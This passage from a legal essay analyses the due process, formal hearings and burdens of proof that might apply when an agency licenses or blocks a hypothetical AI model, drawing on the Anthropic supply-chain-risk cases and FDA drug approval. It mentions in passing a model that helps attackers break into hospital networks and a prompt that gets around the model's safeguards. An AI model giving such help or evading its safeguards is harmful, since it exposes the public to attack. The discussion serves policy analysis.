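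Suppose the agency believes that M will help strangers break into hospital networks, because evaluators saw it do so. The developer reads the evaluators' report and notices that they tested a copy of M with its safeguards switched off. The developer can explain this in a two-page letter, and a day of cross-examination would add very little. But if the dispute is over whether the evaluators gave M hints during the test, questioning them might be worthwhile.

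When the developer must be heard depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If allowing a week for a written reply would cut the chance of wrongly blocking M from 10 percent to 4 percent, and a wrongful block would cost the developer $50 million, the week would save the developer an average of $3 million (6 percent of $50 million). Courts weigh this kind of benefit against the harm the public might suffer in the meantime, though they don't calculate it this way. Waiting a week would do the public almost no harm if M is still on the developer's own computers and the developer agrees not to release it during that time, but it could do great harm if thousands of criminals are already using M.

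The developer of a released model has a stronger claim to a hearing than the developer of an unreleased one, but the government also has a stronger argument for blocking a released model before the hearing.

### What the developer can see

A developer can't make much use of a chance to reply if it doesn't know what it is replying to. Ralls had met with the committee reviewing its purchase and had given it evidence, but nobody had shown Ralls the evidence against the purchase. The D.C. Circuit held that due process required the government to tell Ralls what it was going to do, give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and let it rebut that evidence. The court could review the procedure even though a statute barred it from reviewing whether the President was right about the wind farms.

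*Ralls* therefore adds much of the procedure that the APA doesn't require for informal decisions. If M's developer has a protected interest, the agency can't withhold an unclassified test report from it merely because the report would be embarrassing or the agency is in a hurry. The California court reads *Hesai* to require the agency to hand over such material, and to allow at least a written rebuttal, before it labels an organization a national security risk. The agency can act first only if it shows a particular need to.

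*Ralls* lets the government withhold classified evidence, however. This could be a large exception for AI, because a report on how M attacks computer networks may contain details that the government has good reason to classify. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave somewhat more protection in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), where the Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets. The court held that the Treasury should have looked for ways to share the substance of its classified evidence, such as providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. But it also found that this failure had not changed the result, so it did not overturn the charity's designation on that ground.

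An AI developer could often use such an arrangement better than a charity could. Anthropic, for example, held a Top Secret facility clearance when its dispute with the Pentagon began. A developer also has the model, so if the agency tells it how the evaluators ran a test, it can repeat the test and see whether it gets the same result.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

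On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. In a social media post on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

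The formal designations came on March 3, under two statutes. Anthropic learned of them the next day and filed two court challenges on March 9 because, by law, only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under one of the statutes.

### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including due process. She found a liberty interest under the stigma-plus doctrine and did not decide whether the company also had a property interest. The government argued that the label could not have hurt Anthropic much because its revenue had grown in the spring. She replied that the growth came after she had temporarily blocked the measures in March.

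A four-page memorandum dated March 2, after both social media posts, contained the government's entire rationale. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He mainly feared that the company would disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company disapproved of the military's actions.

Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it could not interfere with a Claude model during operations. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department installs it. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the claim about such interference. Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding in advance, but it did not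 see the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued.

The government's fallback argument was that a future model might contain hidden weaknesses. Judge Lin answered that the department controls when it installs a new model, so it had time to hear from the company first. She accepted that real urgency can justify acting without notice, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but the government had shown no such urgency here. Secrecy did not justify skipping notice either, because the government had filed its whole administrative record in public.

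She also rejected the argument that Anthropic could sue or ask the department to reconsider. Those remedies come after the damage, and without urgency, the Constitution required the department to let Anthropic respond first. The statute lets the department limit what it discloses, but that made no difference because an agency can comply with a statute and still violate due process.

The designation failed on other grounds too. The statute required a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record contained only that conclusion, with no discussion of alternatives. Department regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin concluded that the department's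 explanation was a pretext and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it publicly.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the other statute, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and government users had run into such refusals more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

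This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no secret means of switching Claude off. When Anthropic said it had none, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI companies. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without first examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a less drastic solution.

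The majority held that due process allowed the department to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it, because the department needed to move quickly, promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons, and then gave it a fair chance to contest them. Bot Mutiny reports that the department sent a supplementary notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his mind.

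Anthropic also argued that the department had broken the statute's rule on advance notice. The majority held that any such error was harmless, because the company had since made its case and lost. This reasoning would make it fairly easy for an agency to skip notice, because the agency could act first, reject the company's objections later, and then cite the rejection as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. A company usually has its best chance of persuading an official before the official commits to a decision, and Hegseth had publicly called this one final. In *Hesai*, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused to presume that a chance to respond before the decision became final would have had no effect.

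The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces that part of the opinion. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but he noted that Anthropic had advocated restrictions for years while the department kept giving it work. The department acted only when contract negotiations failed, so he found that the company was excluded for its refusal to agree rather than for its advocacy.

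Henderson did not decide the First Amendment question, because in her view the statute did not authorize the exclusion. The majority had relied on the word "manipulate," which appears in the statute alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She read the word as covering similarly deceptive acts, not a supplier's open insistence on the terms of its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

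### Why the two courts disagreed

The statutes account for much of the difference.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (California) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
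| Notice to the company | The statute relies on written findings and a report to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |

Under section 3252, the department needed evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage, and a few refused prompts were far from enough. The California record contained one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority read section 4713 as applying regardless of the company's motives, so under that reading even a well-meant refusal is evidence of risk. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

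The same Constitution applies in both courts, but the statute can affect how much process is due because it determines which mistakes matter. If the legal question is whether Anthropic can secretly disable Claude, a letter from the company's engineers could change the answer. A hearing would have had less to correct if the question is whether Anthropic restricts what Claude will do, because the company agrees that it does. The hearing might still have helped on other points, such as whether testing each new version was an adequate safeguard, or whether the department had misunderstood the dispute over the operation abroad.

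The two courts also had different records. Judge Lin had a thin file, and the government had abandoned the main technical claim in it. The D.C. Circuit had the results of several more months of argument within the department, including a formal refusal to reconsider.

The two courts still disagreed about urgency. The same official had made the decisions under review, about the same company and on the same day, but Judge Lin saw no emergency while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a need to act quickly. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it had treated the meaning of an urgent interest as one of the hard questions in the case. It also weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets its AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC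 v. United States Department of War*.

The department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which weakens the case for urgency. It is hard to see why the department could not have given Anthropic a week of that time to reply, even if replacing the model would take all 180 days and the department urgently needed to stop relying on it for anything new.

*Hesai* remains binding in the D.C. Circuit because one three-judge panel can't overrule another. The two decisions are consistent if the conflict with Anthropic created the kind of particular need that *Hesai* accepts as a reason for acting before giving notice. A later court could also read the Anthropic decision more broadly, as allowing an agency to give notice afterward whenever it says a national security matter is urgent, which would leave *Hesai* with little effect.

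It is also unclear how much either court needed to know about Claude in particular. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. In the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind. If unpredictability were enough to justify exclusion, the department would have had a reason to exclude every large language model, which is an argument for a general rule. The majority's final opinion relied on facts about Anthropic's own restrictions and conduct, which are a better basis for excluding one company.

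### Appeals, and the limits of these cases

Both rulings could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel to reconsider, or the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words indicated a narrower purpose.

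In California, the government appealed Judge Lin's temporary order in the spring, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. For now, her August ruling sets aside one designation, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the other in force.

Even a final answer would not settle what process the developer of M should get, because both cases are about government purchasing. The department could have stopped buying Claude without designating anybody, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier. Nobody stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. (The government's export-control letter of June 2026 is a different kind of measure, and comes up later with other emergency action.)

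A ban on releasing M would harm its developer more than losing any single customer would, which is a reason to require more process. But the public can't easily protect itself from a model that other people are using to attack it, while a customer can remove a model it distrusts from its own systems. A court might therefore accept a claim of urgency more readily in a release case if M is already out or about to be.

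If M is unreleased and its developer will wait, *Hesai* and *Ralls* are better guides than the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic decision. Even an agency that doubts that the developer has a protected interest would be wise to send it the unclassified test results and give it a week or two to reply in writing. This is a small burden, and the agency may learn from the reply, for example, that its evaluators had switched off the safeguards.

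## Does the decision need a formal hearing, and who has the burden of proof in it?

The Constitution may require only that M's developer get a week to reply in writing, but Congress can require a formal hearing. This is a trial-type proceeding with a presiding officer, sworn evidence and a decision based on that evidence alone. Whether Order O needs one depends mostly on the wording of the licensing statute.

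### The words that trigger a formal hearing

The APA generally requires trial-type hearings only when another statute requires an adjudication "to be determined on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" (section 554, as published by the National Archives). If Congress puts that phrase in an AI licensing statute, the developer normally gets the full procedure.

But two of Section 554's exceptions could matter for AI. One covers military and foreign affairs functions, and the government might invoke it if the Department of War ran the permit system. The other covers decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections." If M scored 61 on a test with a pass mark of 70, an official could argue that there was nothing to hold a hearing about. That argument would be weaker if the official also had to judge how dangerous a model with that score would be, because the decision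 would no longer rest solely on the test.

A developer might also argue that a hearing required by the Constitution triggers the formal procedures. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in a 1950 deportation case, *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*, but courts have rarely extended it. Since *Mathews*, they have usually asked how much procedure the situation calls for.

### When the statute mentions only a "hearing"

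Many statutes require a hearing without using the words "on the record." The statute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Company* (1973) let the Interstate Commerce Commission make rules "after hearing" on what railroads pay to use each other's freight cars. Congress had expanded this power in 1966 because of a chronic shortage of cars, and by 1969 senators were complaining that the agency held too many hearings and did too little. The agency then set new charges using only written statements, and two railroads sued because it had refused to hear them in person. The Court held that "after hearing" did not trigger the formal procedures and that the written statements satisfied the hearing requirement.

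Those charges were a general rule. Five years later, in *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reached the opposite result for a single applicant. A utility wanted to discharge cooling water from a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, 39 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than it came in. The water pollution statute required an opportunity for a "public hearing." The court presumed that Congress wants a formal hearing when an agency adjudicates, unless the statute indicates otherwise. It reasoned that people would often dispute the facts about a particular discharge, and that without a closed record the EPA could decide the fate of an estuary on evidence no court would see.

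The challengers in *Seacoast* were environmental groups, and the applicant argued against a formal hearing. Similarly, in a case about M, critics who think the agency is about to let M out too easily might be the ones who want a formal hearing.

The D.C. Circuit had once endorsed a similar presumption, but abandoned it in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA* (1989), which concerned orders to clean up leaks at hazardous waste sites. The court relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Since "public hearing" was ambiguous, the EPA could choose an informal one. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, also abandoned the presumption in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). A Massachusetts power station had asked for a formal hearing on the same kind of permit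 as in *Seacoast*, but the EPA had since abolished formal hearings for these permits, and the court deferred to the agency. The Ninth Circuit's similar 1977 ruling, *Marathon Oil*, remained formally in effect, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure & Practice*.

Jordan (2009), in *Chevron and Hearing Rights*, objected that the courts had accepted deference on this question without analyzing it thoroughly. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so courts now interpret statutes for themselves. The majority said it was not overturning earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The EPA can therefore probably keep its informal hearings under the two statutes in those cases, but a new AI statute would have no such ruling to support informal hearings.

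If that statute promised only a "hearing," M's developer could cite the Attorney General's 1947 manual, which was written on the assumption that a required hearing in an adjudication ordinarily means a decision on the evidence from that hearing. The government could answer that courts have treated "hearing" as ambiguous for decades, and that Congress would have added "on the record" if it had wanted a formal hearing. The government probably has the better argument for a statute passed now, but Congress can avoid the lawsuit by specifying the kind of hearing it wants. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, expects that Congress may respond to the end of *Chevron* with more specific statutes or more express grants of discretion to agencies.

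| Wording of the AI statute | What M's developer gets |
|---|---|
| "On the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" | A formal hearing, unless an exception in section 554 applies |
| "After opportunity for a hearing" | Uncertain until a court decides what Congress meant |
| "After an informal hearing under procedures the agency prescribes" | The hearing described in the agency's own rules |
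| No mention of a hearing | A brief statement of the reasons for a denial |

Due process may add to what the developer gets under any of these wordings.

Congress could model an informal hearing on the one in *Chemical Waste*. The EPA gave the site's operator the documents it had considered, apart from privileged internal ones. The operator could submit written evidence and speak at a hearing, with help from lawyers and technical advisers. An agency lawyer with no previous connection to the case presided. Nobody could cross-examine witnesses, but in the more complex cases the operator could ask permission to send the EPA up to 25 written questions.

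The EPA kept formal hearings for orders that imposed fines or that suspended or revoked a site's authority to operate. The court therefore didn't approve informal hearings for the closest equivalent to taking M off the market.

### Inside a formal hearing

If the statute does contain the full phrase and the agency's staff oppose M's first permit, the agency must give the developer timely notice of the hearing's time, place and legal basis, and of the facts and legal points in dispute. The agency must also consider settlement offers if there is time, so the developer could propose an extra safeguard and perhaps avoid the hearing.

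Under section 556, also from the National Archives, the head of the agency can preside over the hearing, but an administrative law judge often does. The judge is an agency employee who has some independence from the rest of the agency and can put witnesses under oath, issue subpoenas that the law authorizes, and rule on evidence. The rules of evidence are looser than in court, so a written report from M's evaluators can be evidence even if its authors never testify.

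The developer may present its own evidence, rebut the staff's evidence, and conduct whatever cross-examination is "required for a full and true disclosure of the facts." For a first license, the agency can take some or all of the evidence in writing if this doesn't prejudice anyone.

Courts have disagreed about how useful it is to question technical experts. In *Seacoast*, the First Circuit thought questioning them could be especially important because their credibility mattered in a dispute over how they interpreted the data. In *Chemical Waste*, the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's view that technical disputes seldom depend on a witness's credibility. In a hearing on M, credibility might matter if the two sides disagreed about how hard the evaluators had tried to break its safeguards.

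The agency must then decide using only the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed in the case. The EPA broke this rule in *Seacoast*. A regional official had found that the utility supplied too little data on how well local sea life tolerates heat. A panel of EPA scientists advising the agency head agreed that the record contained little on this but wrote that the scientific literature contained a good deal. The agency head relied on the panel and approved the discharge. The court held that staff may sift and analyze the evidence but may not add to it, as the panel had done, making up for the applicant's failure to prove its case.

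An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Its engineers will know of studies that nobody has filed, and may have tried M themselves. If they want the agency to rely on any of this, they have to put it in the record, where the other side can answer it.

Section 557 bars interested people outside the agency from discussing the merits privately with the officials who will decide. Neither the developer's chief executive nor a competitor who wanted M blocked could phone the head of the agency to argue their case. An official who receives such a call has to put it on the public record, and the agency can rule against a party that knowingly broke the ban. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit applied the ban to the President and the White House staff. A formal hearing would make it harder for a White House to decide privately whether M gets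 a license.

After the hearing, the administrative law judge usually writes an initial decision, which the parties can challenge before the head of the agency, who can decide the whole case afresh. For a first license, the agency can instead issue a tentative decision for the parties to criticize. Either way, the final decision must include findings and reasons on every material issue. If the head rejects the administrative law judge's view of the facts, a reviewing court will consider that disagreement when deciding whether substantial evidence supports the result.

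In most formal cases, staff who investigated or argued the case may not help decide it. Section 554 lifts this restriction for initial licenses, so the engineers who tested M and opposed its first permit could advise the agency head on whether to grant it, but not on whether to revoke it later.

The exception helps a small agency that has only one team able to understand M. But the developer's opponents in the hearing may also be privately advising the person who decides. Congress could require separate teams in the AI statute, and this would be worth the expense if the agency could hire enough qualified people.

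### Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced

Unless a statute provides otherwise, section 556 puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order," whoever is asking for it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Labor Department had a "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming disability benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, won black lung benefits under this rule.

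The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. It concluded that when Congress passed the APA in 1946, lawyers understood "burden of proof" to mean the duty to persuade, not just the duty to produce some evidence. Ondecko was asking for the order, so he had to lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. By the same reasoning, an AI agency would need authorization from Congress to adopt a policy of revoking permits in evenly balanced cases.

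The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard of proof in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). After a formal hearing, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had barred a mutual fund manager from much of the industry for violations that included fraud. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence, but the Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. An agency could therefore revoke M's permit under that standard even if this would ruin the developer.

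The party asking for an order has the burden of proof. A developer applying for a permit therefore has to show that M qualifies, while an agency seeking to revoke the permit has to show that M should lose it. The agency also has the burden if developers need no permit and it wants an order to stop M.

The head of the agency might hear all the evidence and think it exactly as likely as not that M's safeguards meet the legal standard. On that evidence, M would stay off the market if it had no permit yet, but would stay on the market if it already had one.

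The burden therefore matters most when nobody knows how to test for a danger well. A developer would have a reason to get its permit before better tests exist, because afterward the agency would have the burden of proof. Congress could reduce this advantage by making permits last only a year, so that the developer had to prove its case again at each renewal. But under section 558, a permit for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application, so M would stay on the market for as long as the agency took to decide.

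The burden is less clear when a developer wants an unconditional permit and the staff want to add a condition, such as monitoring for misuse. The developer is asking for the permit, but the legislative history of the APA suggests that a party who wants a different result has a burden on that point. An AI statute should settle this, since the agency may impose conditions much more often than it refuses permits.

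The agency can meet a preponderance standard without showing that M will probably cause a disaster. If the statute allows revocation for a "significant risk," and the agency reasonably treats a 1 percent chance of a disaster as significant, the agency must show that the chance is more likely than not to be at least 1 percent. Congress can make revocation easier or harder by changing the level of risk it requires, without changing the standard of proof.

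Section 556 governs only formal hearings. In an informal proceeding, the licensing statute or the agency's rules may assign the burden. If neither does, a court would probably follow the usual presumption that the party seeking relief has the burden of persuasion, which the Supreme Court applied to special education hearings in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005).

### A warning before the agency withdraws a permit

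Even if the statute doesn't require a formal hearing, section 558(c) gives a developer with a permit some protection. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must tell the holder in writing what facts might justify this. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it is complying with the law, or to start complying.

If a researcher finds a prompt that gets around M's safeguards, the agency would write to the developer, who might fix the problem in ten days, leaving the agency with no case to bring. The warning period can be short. Under its rule *Opportunity for compliance*, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gives holders of explosives licenses 15 days to respond. The FDA's rule for biological products, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a "reasonable period."

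The agency can skip the warning if the violation was willful, for example because the developer knew about the flaw and hid it. It can also skip the warning when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise." An agency could readily invoke this broad exception against a dangerous model, but it would struggle to explain why it couldn't wait ten days for a fix if nobody was exploiting the flaw. Neither exception removes the developer's right to whatever hearing the licensing statute requires.

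The chance to comply also helps little if M has met every requirement and a new test then reveals an ability nobody anticipated. The developer has nothing to correct, and the agency may have no legal ground to revoke the license. Congress could deal with this by making new evidence of danger a sufficient ground for revocation.

### Delay, cost and secrets

The utility in *Seacoast* applied for its permit in August 1974. The agency held one hearing in January 1975 and a formal one in the spring of 1976, and it reversed itself twice. In February 1978 a court told it to reconsider. If a hearing on M took that long, M would be obsolete before anyone knew whether it could be released.

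Formal hearings also cost more. In *Chemical Waste*, the EPA estimated that informal hearings would cost it about half as much as formal ones. The waste companies replied that technical staff write better reports when they know that someone may question them. The D.C. Circuit thought this benefit would offset only a modest part of the savings. But it also supposed that informal hearings could cause trouble where an operator had a lot of money at stake and trial-type procedures would greatly help to resolve the issues. A dispute over a billion-dollar model could be such a case if two teams of evaluators contradicted each other.

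Much of the delay is avoidable. The agency can take most testimony in writing and limit cross-examination to specific disputes. The First Circuit upheld NRC rules that, by the court's description, greatly reduced the formality of reactor licensing hearings (Selya, 2004). Congress can also set a deadline, say ninety days for a decision on a first permit, but it would have to specify what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would allow the release of a model that the agency hadn't finished examining, while automatic denial would let the agency block M by doing nothing.

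Secrecy is a harder problem because the parties are entitled to the record, and a competitor or an advocacy group may be one of them. A hearing on M might involve training methods that competitors would want to see and instructions that criminals could use to defeat its safeguards.

Administrative law judges usually protect trade secrets with a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and outside experts read the sensitive documents but forbids them to share what they learn. The judge closes the hearing while witnesses discuss the secrets, and the public gets an edited transcript. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority.

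In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had received under a statutory promise of confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress amended the law to warn that the EPA might disclose it. An AI statute should therefore specify in advance which test results will become public.

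Dangerous details that aren't trade secrets may have less protection from disclosure. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy refused to release maps showing the effects of possible explosions at a weapons depot, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court held that this exemption didn't cover the maps but left open whether another might. The government could have similar difficulty withholding its own unclassified report on how to break M's safeguards. Congress could specifically exempt such details from public disclosure while letting the developer's experts see them under a protective order.

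### Fines

An agency that can refuse M a permit after its own hearing may still have to go to court to fine its developer. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had used an in-house proceeding to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge resembled a common-law claim. *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth, 2026) counts the decision among several that have moved power away from agencies.

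Refusing or revoking a permit to protect the public doesn't order the developer to pay anything and has no close equivalent in a common-law suit for damages. *Jarkesy* therefore probably doesn't prevent an agency from deciding on M's permit itself. A fine for lying about M's test results would be the most open to challenge under *Jarkesy*, because it closely resembles a penalty for fraud. A fine for releasing M without a permit is easier to defend, because in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court allowed an agency to impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. The safest design for Congress is to let the agency decide on permits and require it to sue in federal court for fines.

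## How does the FDA decide on one drug, and who has to prove what?

A company must prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. People who want the government to license AI models often cite this system, which Congress built in response to two disasters.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, recounts that the liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required evidence of safety, but a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

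In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept replying that the application was incomplete, which restarted the FDA's deadline to object each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them, so a drug now stays off the market if the agency does nothing.

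### From application to refusal

Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The company's application includes its studies, a description of how it makes the drug, and its proposed label. The FDA judges the drug for the use stated on that label.

Under the statute, the FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not done adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe. It must also refuse if the results show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. Other grounds for refusal include too little information to decide on safety, a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works, poor manufacturing, and a misleading label.

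Most of these grounds are gaps in the company's evidence. If a company never checks whether its drug damages the liver, the FDA can refuse approval without finding that it does. If Congress used the same wording for AI, the developer of Model M would be denied a license for leaving out a recognized test of whether M helps people attack computer networks, even if M gave no such help.

The FDA's substantial-evidence test is much stricter than the test of the same name that courts use to review an agency's findings. The company needs "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what the label claims. Doctors' testimony that the drug helped their patients can't replace these investigations, however many doctors give it. Each investigation has to separate the drug's effect from other possible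 causes of improvement, such as the natural course of the disease and the placebo effect. Researchers normally do this by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, assigning patients to the two groups at random, and keeping both patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug.

Passing this test isn't enough for approval, because the benefits also have to outweigh the risks. A drug with greater risks may need larger and more certain benefits.

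The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice. If a drug has a new active ingredient, the agency must either consult a committee or explain why it didn't. The committee hears from the company and FDA staff at a public meeting and usually votes, but the vote doesn't bind the agency. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted against treating one trial as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab seven months later, relying on the drug's effect on plaques in the brain.

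If the FDA's reviewers are not satisfied, they send the company a "complete response letter," which explains what is wrong with the application and suggests how to fix it. The company can then do more work and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for the opportunity for a hearing. If it asks, the FDA must either approve the drug or issue a notice of opportunity for a hearing, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* provides. (An NDA is a new drug application.)

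After the notice, the company has 30 days to request a hearing. It must give the FDA the studies it relies on, including protocols and raw data, unless the application already contains them. The FDA grants a hearing only if it finds a real factual dispute. Otherwise, it denies the request and refuses to approve the drug.

The company can challenge the refusal in a federal court of appeals. Under section 355, the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Here "substantial evidence" has the looser meaning that courts use. The company generally can't raise an objection in court that it didn't raise with the FDA.

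### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials, because the 1962 statute refers to "investigations" in the plural. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence." Many drugs then reached the market with one main trial, but the FDA still usually expected two.

In February 2026, FDA Commissioner Martin Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default for new drugs. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Makary and Prasad have since left their posts, but in June the agency issued similar draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial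 Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Comments were due by September 22.

The confirmatory evidence might come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or from trials of similar drugs. If it comes only from early studies, the main trial has to be more persuasive. The FDA can still ask for a second trial.

Whether one trial is enough depends partly on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 50 work. Each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time and passes a useless one 2.5 percent of the time, which is the error rate the FDA commonly accepts. About 45 working drugs and 24 useless ones will pass, so about a third of the successes are false. If 500 of the drugs work instead, about 450 working drugs and 12 useless ones will pass. The draft warns that the usual error rate may be too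 lenient for a single trial when there was little reason to expect success. If the drugs that passed in the first example went through a second trial, fewer than one useless drug would be expected to pass, but about 4 of the 45 working drugs would fail.

Companies have no right to the new default, because the draft binds neither the FDA nor anyone else, and the statute still puts the burden of proof on the applicant. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the FDA could in practice have to justify demanding a second trial. An AI agency could similarly change how much testing it usually expects without changing who has the burden of proof, and developers might care more about the amount of testing.

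### Why formal hearings are rare

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, so the FDA had to review thousands of older products. It couldn't hold a trial-type hearing on each. In 1970 it issued regulations describing an adequate and well-controlled study, and said it would refuse a hearing to a company that had no such study.

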